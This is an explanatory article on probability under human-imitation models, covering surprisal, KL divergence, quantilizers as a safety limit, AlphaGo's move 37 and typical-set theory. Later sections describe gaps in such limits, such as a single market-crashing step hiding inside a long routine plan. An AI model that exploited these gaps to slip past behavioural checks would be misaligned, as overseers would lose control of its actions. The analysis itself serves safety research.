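# What it means for an action to be improbable under a human-imitation model

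## What does a human-imitation model assign a probability to?

A human-imitation model is a statistical model that learns from records of human behaviour to predict what a person will do next. In a given situation, it assigns a probability to every action the person could take, such as every legal move in a chess game or every word that could continue a sentence. Programmers use these models to create humanlike chess opponents and to generate text. AI safety researchers have also proposed using the probabilities to limit how far an AI system may stray from ordinary human conduct, so that it would rarely take an action to which the model assigns a very low probability.

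How much protection this offers depends on what "improbable" refers to, and it can refer to several different quantities. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the models assign probabilities.

### Training on human choices

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a chess system that predicts the move a human of a given strength will play, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Maia consists of nine neural networks, each of which learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow band of skill on the website Lichess. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar network in AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a professional Go player without a handicap. That network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million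 positions on an online Go server.

Training works in much the same way in both games. The software feeds the network a position from a recorded game, and the network returns a probability for each legal move. The software then computes a penalty, called the log loss or cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the move the human made. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce that penalty and goes on to the next position.

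The average logarithmic penalty is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in some situation 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns 50% to each. A model that assigns 99% to A averages 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever someone chooses B.

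Language models learn in the same way, with text as the record of what people did. The "situation" is the text so far, and the "action" is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, attributes everything such a model knows to this repeated guessing of the next word. If the same opening words recur in the training text with different continuations, the model learns the distribution of those continuations (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models*, lecture notes). Chatbot developers start with a purely predictive model and train it further to earn high ratings for its answers. Its probabilities then describe its own behaviour rather than that of the people who wrote the text, so only the predictive model is a human-imitation model in the sense used here.

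The AlphaGo team's network ranked the human's move first in 57.0% of positions that were not in its training data. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports that a version with less information about the board did so in 55.7% of positions, and that its five most probable moves included the human's almost 90% of the time. In chess, Maia-3, the latest model in the Maia line, ranks the human's move first 57.1% of the time (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026).

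These percentages concern only the moves that the model rates most probable. For improbable moves, the average log loss is more informative because it takes account of the probability that the model gave to whatever the human played. For a small version of Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues report an average loss of 1.387 per move. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that corresponds to a probability of about one in four. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) scores its chess models by perplexity, which converts the average loss into a number of equally likely options. A loss of 1.387 gives a perplexity of 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing at random among four moves. A chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so the model has narrowed the options considerably. But common cases dominate the average, so a good average loss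 is weak evidence that the model assigns the right probability to a move that people make once in ten thousand games.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that most chess positions occur only once. For such a position, there aren't enough games to count how often people choose each move, so the network has to extrapolate from similar positions. Its output is an estimate of a human frequency that nobody has observed.

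### From one move to a whole plan

Every probability these models produce is conditional, meaning it is the probability of an action given some stated information. The notation is P(action | situation), where the bar means "given". *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) uses the example P(fish | Thanks for all the), the probability that the next word is "fish" when the preceding words are "Thanks for all the". "Fish" has a quite different probability after "The judge adjourned the".

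A human-imitation model can condition on more than the immediate situation. Maia-3 uses the board and both players' ratings. It also uses the previous seven positions, because people's earlier moves reveal something of their plans and weaknesses. When Monroe and colleagues removed that history from the small version, its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.0%. The same move on the same board can therefore have several probabilities, each correct for the information it is conditioned on.

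To get from single moves to a plan, meaning a whole sequence of moves, one multiplies. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given everything that came before:

P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂)

By the chain rule, the probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each conditional on what came before. Suppose a chess player plans to move a knight across the board in three moves. The model gives the first knight move a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 after the opponent's reply, and the third 0.1 after the next reply. The probability of the plan is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The opponent's replies are part of the situation the model conditions on, so the product doesn't include their probabilities. Similarly, the probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its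 tokens, each conditional on the preceding text.

### Surprisal

Products of many small probabilities are awkward to handle, so people often work with logarithms instead. The surprisal of an action is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. An action with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal increases as the action becomes less likely.

| Probability | Surprisal in nats |
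|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.39 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 |

Each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 nats of surprisal. The training penalty described above, the log loss on a move, is the surprisal of the human's choice under the model.

Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisals of successive moves add up. The three knight moves have surprisals of 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30 nats, so the plan has a surprisal of 3.91 nats, which corresponds to a probability of one in fifty. Plans with the same total can have their surprisal spread differently across moves. For example, a plan can reach 9.2 nats through a single one-in-ten-thousand move or through four consecutive one-in-ten moves.

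### Comparing an agent with the model

Surprisal describes one action or one plan. To say how far an agent's behaviour as a whole departs from the human pattern, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the model's. Then average these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it:

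KL(agent ‖ model) = sum over actions of agent(a) × ln( agent(a) / model(a) )

Suppose the model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the agent takes each half the time. The 90% action contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 and the 10% action contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, so the divergence is 0.51 nats. An agent that copied the model exactly would score zero. An agent that always took the 10% action would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is that action's surprisal. If the agent ever takes an action to which the model gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

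Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this measure is appealing for safety because the penalty is large when an agent often does something the model rates as very unlikely, even if the absolute difference between the agent's probability and the model's is small. Developers of leading language models already use it when they train a purely predictive model to be a chatbot, penalising the chatbot for drifting away from the original model. Over a long run of actions, the divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, just as a plan's surprisal is the sum of its moves' surprisals.

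The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping the agent and the model in the example gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. The two orders also have different uses. Training a model to imitate people reduces the divergence of the people from the model, which penalizes the model for giving too little probability to things that people do. It does much less to prevent the model from giving a little too much probability to things that people would never do. A limit on an agent depends on the model giving the right probabilities to exactly those actions, and Cohen and colleagues base their criticism of such limits on this gap.

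### Quantilizers

The safety proposal that depends most directly on these probabilities is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in 2015. Taylor was responding to a familiar problem, in which an AI system that picks the action that scores highest on its goal exploits any mistake in how its designers wrote the goal. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if that were profitable and its instructions did not mention crashes.

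A quantilizer chooses at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution, rather than taking the top-scoring action. The base distribution is a probability distribution over actions that its designers regard as reasonably safe to draw from. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, which is the system's estimate of the average score each would earn on its goal. It goes down the list from the top, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q, and discards the actions below that point. It then draws one of the remaining actions, each with probability equal to its base probability divided by q.

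With q = 0.1 and some invented numbers for the stock trader, the result looks like this:

| Action | Expected utility | Base probability | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a crash and profit from it | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Bet on a few well-researched companies | 60 | 0.029 | 0.29 |
| Buy a broad mix of shares | 50 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Buy government bonds | 30 | 0.35 | 0 |
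| Hold cash | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two actions use up 0.03 of the allowance of 0.1. The broad mix of shares has a probability of 0.12, but only 0.07 of that fits in what remains. A system that maximised its score would cause the crash every time. An imitator of human traders would do so once in a thousand tries, and the quantilizer does so once in a hundred. "The best 10%" means the best actions that together make up 10% of the base probability, however many actions that is. There might be a million ingenious ways to crash a market, but if people hardly ever attempt any of them, together they take up very little of that 10%.

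The parameter q controls how closely a quantilizer imitates its base distribution. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the quantilizer is a pure imitator at q = 1, and that as q approaches zero it always picks the best action to which the base distribution gives any probability. Taylor proved a bound on the expected harm a quantilizer can do, relative to its base distribution.

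According to MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the design, the goal is meant to steer the system towards good results, possibly in novel ways, while the base distribution keeps it to safer and more predictable strategies. Human actions are a natural source for the base distribution. People trying to reduce cancer rates do not usually do it by spreading another fatal disease, so a system that draws from human actions will seldom do it either, however well the idea scores and even if nobody has written a rule against it.

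A language model trained on human text is also a practical substitute for a handwritten distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that nobody knows how to write one that can be sampled many times without ever producing something terrible. The essay suggests describing the task to the model, asking for a good person's plan, and sampling, but cautions that the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good.

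Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people's play and deliberately misleading scores. In one task, the system controlled a hopping robot that was meant to travel forwards, but the score measured how far the robot leaned. A system that maximised the score leaned forwards and fell over. Quantilizers did better than such maximisers by the true measure on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The experiments therefore support staying close to human behaviour more strongly than they support optimising beyond imitation.

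### What a claim of improbability leaves open

Anyone who uses a quantilizer or a similar limit has to specify which probability it uses. Everyday claims that an action is improbable seldom include this detail. A well-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which reportedly had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played by a human. Such a figure leaves four questions unanswered.

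1. Does it refer to one move or to a whole plan? The chain rule makes these very different numbers, even when they describe the same stretch of behaviour.

2. If it refers to a plan, is it one exact plan, or every plan that shares some feature or leads to the same result? A trader can buy the same shares in a thousand different orders. Each order may be very unlikely although the purchase itself is routine.

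3. Whose behaviour is it about? Maia's nine networks give nine answers for the same chess position, one for each band of skill.

4. Is it the model's estimate, or a fact about what people do and could do? Monroe and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a human move may be hard to predict. Weak players are inconsistent, and no model could remove that uncertainty. Strong players are more consistent, but the thinking behind their moves is sophisticated, and a better model would predict them better. A low probability can come from either source, and the number alone does not show which.

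## What did "one in ten thousand" mean for AlphaGo's move 37?

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in game two and Lee's move 78 in game four both became famous. AlphaGo's developers reported roughly the same probability for both moves.

### The two moves

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it to one on the fourth, so its own stone went on the fifth. That was too high by the conventional wisdom of the time, because it let Lee take a large strip of territory underneath.

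According to Coconote's transcript of the documentary *AlphaGo*, one commentator took the move for a mistake, and another speaker called it bad while admitting that nobody could say why. Lee, who had been outside smoking, thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and resigned after nearly five hours of play. The American Go E-Journal reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from the midpoint of the game, although the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead.

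In game four AlphaGo again had the better position for the first half. Lee needed a way to break into Black's territory in the centre, but the commentators could not find one. He then wedged a white stone between two black ones. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that the professional Michael Redmond called the move brilliant, AlphaGo made a mistake on its next turn, and Lee won after 180 moves. The developers searched the program for a bug and found none. In IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), one of them, Ioannis Antonoglou, attributed the failure to Lee's ingenuity.

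In the film, one of AlphaGo's developers describes checking the program after move 37 and finding a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would have played it. For Lee's move 78, the team found 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page rounds both to 1 in 10,000 and describes Lee's move as "just as unlikely". The surprisals are 9.2 and 9.6 nats, so the rounding makes little difference.

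### The network behind the number

The figure for move 37 almost certainly comes from the policy network that learned by imitating human players, because AlphaGo's search uses that network's probabilities to decide which moves to examine. Most of AlphaGo's neural networks do not predict human moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Another network learned by playing against earlier versions of itself, so its probabilities reflect what it learned about good play rather than how humans play.

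Silver and colleagues report that its training data came from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, which yielded 29.4 million positions. The server's ranks are on a separate scale from professional ranks such as Lee's 9 dan. In 35.4% of the games, the weaker player started with extra stones. The team kept one million positions aside for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million, along with their rotations and reflections.

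The team's reported 57.0% accuracy came from a larger network that averaged its predictions over eight orientations of the board, which was too slow for match play. The network AlphaGo used in matches had 192 filters (pattern detectors) in each layer and picked the human's move 55.4% of the time.

All these details describe the version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. The Seoul version was mostly similar, but its policy and value networks were larger, with 256 filters per layer, and were trained for longer. Its value network also learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, while the earlier one learned from games between copies of a policy network. DeepMind's published list of changes includes no new set of human games. The best available answer is therefore that the number describes the choices of strong amateurs on KGS, but nobody outside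 the company can check the Seoul network's accuracy or its reliability on rare moves.

It is also unclear whether the developers took the one-in-ten-thousand figure from the policy network's probabilities before or after AlphaGo adjusted them for its search. The adjustment raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one, using a setting called temperature that was 0.67 in the Fan Hui match. This can change a small probability several-fold, and only the unadjusted figure estimates how often people play a move.

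If it was the unadjusted one, then the statement is

P(move 37 | this position) ≈ 0.0001

for a player like those in the training data. The network's inputs describe the stones, how recently each was played and a few tactical facts, such as which stones are open to capture. They contain nothing about who is playing, at what rank or with how much time. The network would have given the same number for a hurried amateur and for Lee.

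People have described the figure in ways that mean different things. Google DeepMind's page gives the chance of the move "being used", without specifying by whom. In the film, a speaker discussing move 78 says that only one in ten thousand humans would have found it. That is a claim about how ability varies between people, and the network's output doesn't support it, because different populations can produce the same average. The average would be 1 in 10,000 if every player had that chance of choosing the move, or if one player in 10,000 always chose it and the rest never did. According to the film, Lee said the wedge was the only move he could see, so he may have been almost certain to play it in that position.

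### How a search can choose a move that people avoid

The imitation network's probability is a starting point for AlphaGo's search. Researchers call it a prior, because it is what the program has before it looks ahead. AlphaGo runs a great many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position, and in each simulation it tries the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + 5 × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

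Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried move a so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is how many of those tried move a. The second term is a bonus that favours moves people are likely to play, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

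Suppose that only two moves are in contention. The human favourite has a prior of 30% and a value of 0.10. The other has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a value of 0.20, but the search treats it as worth zero until it has tried it. After 100 simulations, all spent on the favourite, the favourite scores about 0.25 and the unpopular move 0.005. As the simulations continue, the favourite's bonus shrinks while the unpopular move's bonus grows with √N. After about 46,000 simulations both score 0.107, and the search tries the unpopular move. The result is 0.20, so that move outscores the favourite from then on. After about another 46,000 simulations it is the most tried move, so AlphaGo plays it.

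The Seoul version examined around 60,000 positions a second, so a prior of 1 in 10,000 delays a good move without excluding it. A much lower prior can exclude it in practice. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, the search would take about 400 million simulations, or nearly two hours, to reach the same move.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low prior, and that this estimate came from self-play. The fast policy that AlphaGo used to play simulated games to the end had also learned from human games, so it was an unlikely source of such a high estimate. Bailey also notes that the search involves chance and does not have to try every legal move, so the same program might have played something else.

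Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network guided AlphaGo's search better than the network trained by self-play, even though the self-play network won more than 80% of the games between them. Their explanation is that people consider a varied range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the single best one.

The same mechanism may partly explain game four. When AlphaGo was choosing move 77, the wedge, one of White's possible replies, had a prior of 0.007%. Only some simulations reach a given reply, so the search may have examined the wedge rarely or never. That would explain why AlphaGo allowed the wedge, but not its mistake at move 79, after White had played it.

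A quantilizer with this network as its base distribution and q = 0.1 would play move 37 with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, however highly it rated the move. AlphaGo had no such limit. A program that always played move 37 in that position would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the human model on that turn.

### How often would people make a move this surprising?

The figure is the chance that a human would play move 37 in particular. It doesn't mean that a human makes a move this surprising once in 10,000 turns, because that rate also depends on all the other moves that would have been at least as surprising.

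By move 37 there were 36 stones on the board, which left at most 325 points open. Call a move low-rated if the network gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. Each low-rated move then has a probability of at most 0.0001, and there are at most 325 of them, so together they have at most

325 × 0.0001 = 0.0325

or 3.25%. If people played exactly as the network predicts, they could make a low-rated move in such a position as often as once in about 31 turns.

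That is an upper bound, and the real figure could be far lower. To reach it, nearly every open point would need a probability of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. In practice many of the open points are pointless places to play, and the network probably puts them well below that. The total depends on how far below:

| Average probability of the 325 moves | Combined probability | A person plays one of them |
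|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.25% | once in 31 turns |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.325% | once in 308 turns |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0325% | once in 3,077 turns |

The combined probability is at least 0.01%, because move 37 alone contributes that much. So the model's rate for moves this surprising is between once in 10,000 turns and once in 31, and the one-in-ten-thousand figure does not narrow that range.

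The difference becomes large over a whole game. Lee made 90 of the 180 moves in game four. Adding up the bound over his turns, with fewer open points each time and ignoring captures, gives 2.4. A player who behaved exactly as the network predicts could therefore make up to 2.4 low-rated moves on average in a game of that length. The actual average could be lower, but one such move from Lee is no evidence that the network was wrong about people.

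The developers looked up the probabilities of moves 37 and 78 because the moves had already astonished people, so these two were not chosen at random. Strong players presumably also make low-probability moves that are merely clumsy, but those would have attracted no attention.

The true rate can be measured by counting how many of the recorded human moves in Silver and colleagues' million test positions the network gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn on average, so if the network's probabilities were right, the count should be no more than about 25,000. A clearly higher count would show that the network gives rare human moves too low a probability.

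### Was move 37 beyond humans?

Lee's wedge is the simplest objection to the popular view that the number is evidence AlphaGo found something no person would have found. The network gave the wedge a slightly lower probability than move 37, yet Lee played it under time pressure in a game he was losing.

The two moves were also rare for different reasons. Before the wedge, the commentators were searching for a move that would rescue White and could not see one. Move 37 was easy to see because the shoulder hit is a standard technique, and the commentators recognised it at once, though it was one line higher than they were used to. Strong players avoided it because they had learned that it was a poor trade. A low probability can mean that people don't think of a move, or that they think of it and reject it. The network is trained only on the moves people played, so its probabilities don't distinguish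 between these cases.

Opinion among Go players was less uniform than the film suggests. In emeraldemon's forum thread, *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player relayed a report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move, apparently this one. Another, Robert Jasiek, replied that the professional Takemiya had played reducing moves as high as the sixth line and would probably approve. These are only forum posts, and the report about Gu Li is second-hand, but Jasiek's comparison suggests that move 37 was an extreme example of a style that at least one leading professional already played.

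Later Go programs rate the move highly. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents an analysis by KataGo, which would have played the same move after one other exchange of moves. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37* calls the move very good but not optimal by the standards of stronger programs, which fits KataGo's analysis. The contributor, who is not an expert player, adds that the move did not change the probability of victory and that Lee's reply was the best available.

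The point about the probability of victory is weaker than it sounds, because a program's estimate already assumes strong play from both sides. A good move therefore leaves the estimate roughly where it was, and only mistakes change it much. The point does count against Google DeepMind's description of the move as pivotal, since a good move that was answered by the best reply cannot have decided the game by itself. The programs also rate the move's quality, and a move can be excellent without being one that people could not find. A prediction of how people played in 2016 cannot show whether they could have come to play it, as they have since learned other moves from AI.

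Move 78, though famous, looks weaker under analysis than move 37. A post in the thread started by apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, reports that the commentators Myungwan Kim and Haylee could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly, even though Gu Li had called it divine. It won the game because AlphaGo answered incorrectly. The network had thus given nearly the same probability to a move that later programs rate as good and to one that a correct reply would have defeated.

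## Why is nearly every long plan improbable, even an ordinary one?

Almost any plan longer than a few moves is less probable than AlphaGo's move 37, which had a probability of one in ten thousand, or 9.2 nats. At the small Maia-3's average of 1.387 nats per move, seven moves by a human chess player add up to 9.7 nats. Forty moves, about what one player makes in a full game, add up to 55 nats, so even an ordinary game has a probability of roughly 1 in 10²⁴.

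### A hundred ordinary choices

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and each step is a choice between two equally natural options, such as which of two shops to visit first. Each possible plan then has a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. None of these plans is odd, and the person has to carry out one of them. Each is so improbable because a total probability of one is divided among 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

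Long plans become improbable whenever people have some freedom at each step. If the average surprisal per step is h, a plan of n steps has probability around e^(−hn), which falls exponentially as n grows. A safety rule that forbade any plan with a probability below one in a million would therefore mainly restrict length. With two equally likely options per step, it would allow every plan of 19 steps and forbid every plan of 20.

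### The likeliest plan and the typical plan

Most real choices are less evenly balanced. Suppose instead that at each of the 100 steps a person does the usual thing with probability 0.9 and something unusual with probability 0.1, regardless of the other steps. The most likely single plan, in which every step is usual, has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 in 100,000.

A plan with unusual steps at ten specific places has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or 7.6 in 10¹⁵, so the plan with only usual steps is 3.5 billion times as likely. But there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose the ten places, so the plans with exactly ten unusual steps have a combined probability of 13%.

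| Unusual steps | Probability of one such plan | Number of such plans | Probability of all of them together | Surprisal of one plan in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 3.4% | 21.5 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13% | 32.5 |
| 15 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% | 43.5 |
| 30 | 6.3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.000002% | 76.5 |

Plans with 4 to 16 unusual steps account for 97% of the probability, although they make up only about one in 770 billion possible plans. *The Source Coding Theorem* (MacKay, 2003) uses the same numbers and prints 15 randomly generated sequences. They contain 7 to 16 unusual symbols, and their surprisals range from 25.9 to 45.7 nats, all well above the 10.5 nats of the all-usual sequence.

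Even in a short sequence, the most likely outcome can be both improbable and atypical. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, give the example of 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. All heads is the most likely sequence, but its probability is 0.08%, while the sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of more than 53%. They also cite experiments in which the quality of a language model's text rose with its probability up to a point and then fell; very probable text tends to be repetitive.

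A search for a model's most likely output can therefore find something that people would hardly ever produce. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most likely German translation of an English sentence. For 51.8% of 2,169 test sentences, that translation was empty. It was also empty for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

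The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Beam search, a common shortcut that keeps only a few promising partial translations at a time, scored 30.3 because it missed the empty translations.

Because probability decays exponentially with length, an empty output can be more likely than a good translation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to stopping immediately, and a probability of 0.75 to each word of a good 40-word translation. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The empty output is ten times as likely, even though it would appear only about once in 10,000 samples.

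Stahlberg and Byrne consider the empty translations a fault in the model, which is biased towards short outputs. With a larger model, the likeliest translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences. When they required the output of exact search to be as long as the human translation, exact search did slightly better than beam search. An AI system that always followed the likeliest plan under a human-imitation model could have the same bias, and would then tend to stop early or do nothing.

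### Entropy and equipartition

What typical plans have in common is their surprisal per step. In the main example, a usual step has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and an unusual one 2.303. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is

h = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats

This average is the entropy of a step. When steps depend on earlier ones, the long-run average per step is called the entropy rate. A plan of 100 steps has an expected surprisal of 32.5 nats, the same as the surprisal of a plan with exactly ten unusual steps.

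Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that long sequences cluster around this average. Choose any tolerance and any small probability. Once the plans are long enough, they fall into two classes. The plans in one class have a total probability below the chosen figure, and every plan in the other has a surprisal per step within the chosen tolerance of h. In symbols, for nearly every plan that the model generates,

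−(1/n) × ln P(a₁, …, aₙ) → h as n grows

Information theorists call this the asymptotic equipartition property. A plan is typical if its surprisal per step is within a stated tolerance of h. Shannon also showed that if plans are counted from the most likely down, the number needed to cover any fixed share of the probability grows roughly as e^(hn).

Typical plans can differ greatly in probability, and MacKay warns against taking "equipartition" to mean that they are equally probable. In the main example, a plan with 7 unusual steps is about 530,000 times as likely as one with 13, though both counts are close to the average. The spread in total surprisal grows as the square root of n, the number of steps, so the spread per step shrinks as 1/√n.

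Shannon's proof covered processes with a finite number of internal states. Brockway McMillan in 1953 and Leo Breiman in 1957 extended it to any stationary, ergodic process with a finite set of options. "Stationary" means the statistics do not change over time, and "ergodic" means, roughly, that one long run shows the same frequencies as the process as a whole.

Human behaviour satisfies neither condition very well. People's habits change as they learn and get tired, and people differ from one another. Suppose a model covers a population in which half the people do something unusual at 10% of steps and the other half at 50%. Long plans from the first group have a surprisal of about 0.325 nats per step, and those from the second about 0.693. Almost no long plan has a surprisal near the average of the two, 0.509 nats per step.

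Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version for language models that needs neither condition. It replaces the fixed rate h with the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along the text. The entropy at each point is the expected surprisal of the next token, so the difference between the generated token's surprisal and this entropy averages zero whatever came before. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. The variance of their total grows at most in proportion to n, so the variance of their average shrinks to zero. The proof requires only that nonzero token probabilities stay above some fixed minimum, such as 10⁻¹⁰, so that no single surprisal can be enormous.

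The result was tested on texts generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, some of them 10,240 tokens long. The surprisal per token stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value in every example shown. Some of the longest texts were repetitive or ungrammatical, so a text can be typical of a model without being something a person would write.

### Excess surprisal

A plan's excess surprisal is its surprisal minus the amount expected for a plan of that length. This measures strangeness better than the plan's probability does. Whether an excess is large depends on how much surprisal normally varies.

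In the main example, the number of unusual steps has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. Each unusual step has 2.197 nats more surprisal than a usual one, so the total surprisal has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats. A plan with 30 unusual steps, 20 more than expected, has an excess of 44 nats, or 6.7 standard deviations. The model would generate a plan with 30 or more unusual steps about once in 40 million tries.

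Such odds are best calculated directly. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation underestimates how often extreme cases occur here, and would put the odds below one in ten billion. Mudireddy and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape but is much weaker. It guarantees only that at most 1 in 44 plans lie at least 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

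Longer plans make persistent oddity easier to detect but a single bizarre step harder to detect. Someone who does something unusual at 30% of steps is 6.7 standard deviations above the expected surprisal after 100 steps and 67 above it after 10,000. A single step with a probability of one in a million adds about 13.5 nats of excess surprisal, which is two standard deviations in a plan of 100 steps but only 0.2 in a plan of 10,000. A trader who made 9,999 routine trades and one that crashed the market could easily pass a test of the whole plan, so anyone who uses excess surprisal should also check short stretches and single steps.

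### How much surprisal should one expect?

We can calculate the expected surprisal exactly in the worked example, but for a real model we have to estimate it, and different sources for that estimate give different values.

Mudireddy and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty at each point in a text to estimate how surprising the text should be. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT were both several standard deviations more surprising to Llama 3.1 8B than expected. Part of the excess may arise because their method considered only about 100 candidate tokens at each point, which understated the model's uncertainty. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations less surprising than expected, because the model had memorised them. A safety test based on this comparison could flag an ordinary magazine article.

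The standard also has a weakness when applied to plans. After someone takes one very odd step, the model may be highly uncertain about everything that follows. The expected surprisal then rises along with the actual surprisal, so the later steps show no excess.

One could instead sample many plans from the model and average their surprisals. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that this gives too high a figure for purely predictive language models. They compared 5,000 human-written texts with 5,000 model-generated ones in each test, using models of up to 72 billion parameters. As the texts went on, surprisal per token stayed level or fell slightly in the human ones but kept rising in the models' own.

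Their explanation is that a model sometimes generates a rare token and then has to continue from a context unlike anything in its training data, which makes further errors more likely, and these accumulate. Larger models had nearly the same problem on ordinary prose. At a typical rate of improvement for prose, cutting the discrepancy tenfold would take about ten billion times as much training data, though models improved faster on computer code.

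Ahmed and Singh point out that, in theory, a model can be very accurate on each token and still, in the worst case, produce long texts whose surprisal differs greatly from that of long human texts.

Training a model to follow instructions has the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues found that it makes a model's own outputs more predictable under the model's probabilities, and human text less predictable. In the largest models, the outputs became more predictable than human text. A chatbot's probabilities would therefore understate how likely ordinary human plans are.

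The most defensible comparison is with the surprisal of real human plans that the model did not see in training, because the question is what people do. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) provides some support for using real examples. Its test for unusual images worked markedly better when it used the training images, rather than images sampled from the model, to estimate the expected surprisal.

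Human texts also seem regular enough for such a comparison. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) models a text as a randomly branching tree of smaller and smaller chunks and derives an entropy rate from that model. Entropy estimates for individual texts, including estimates made with a language model's probabilities, approach the predicted rate as the texts get longer.

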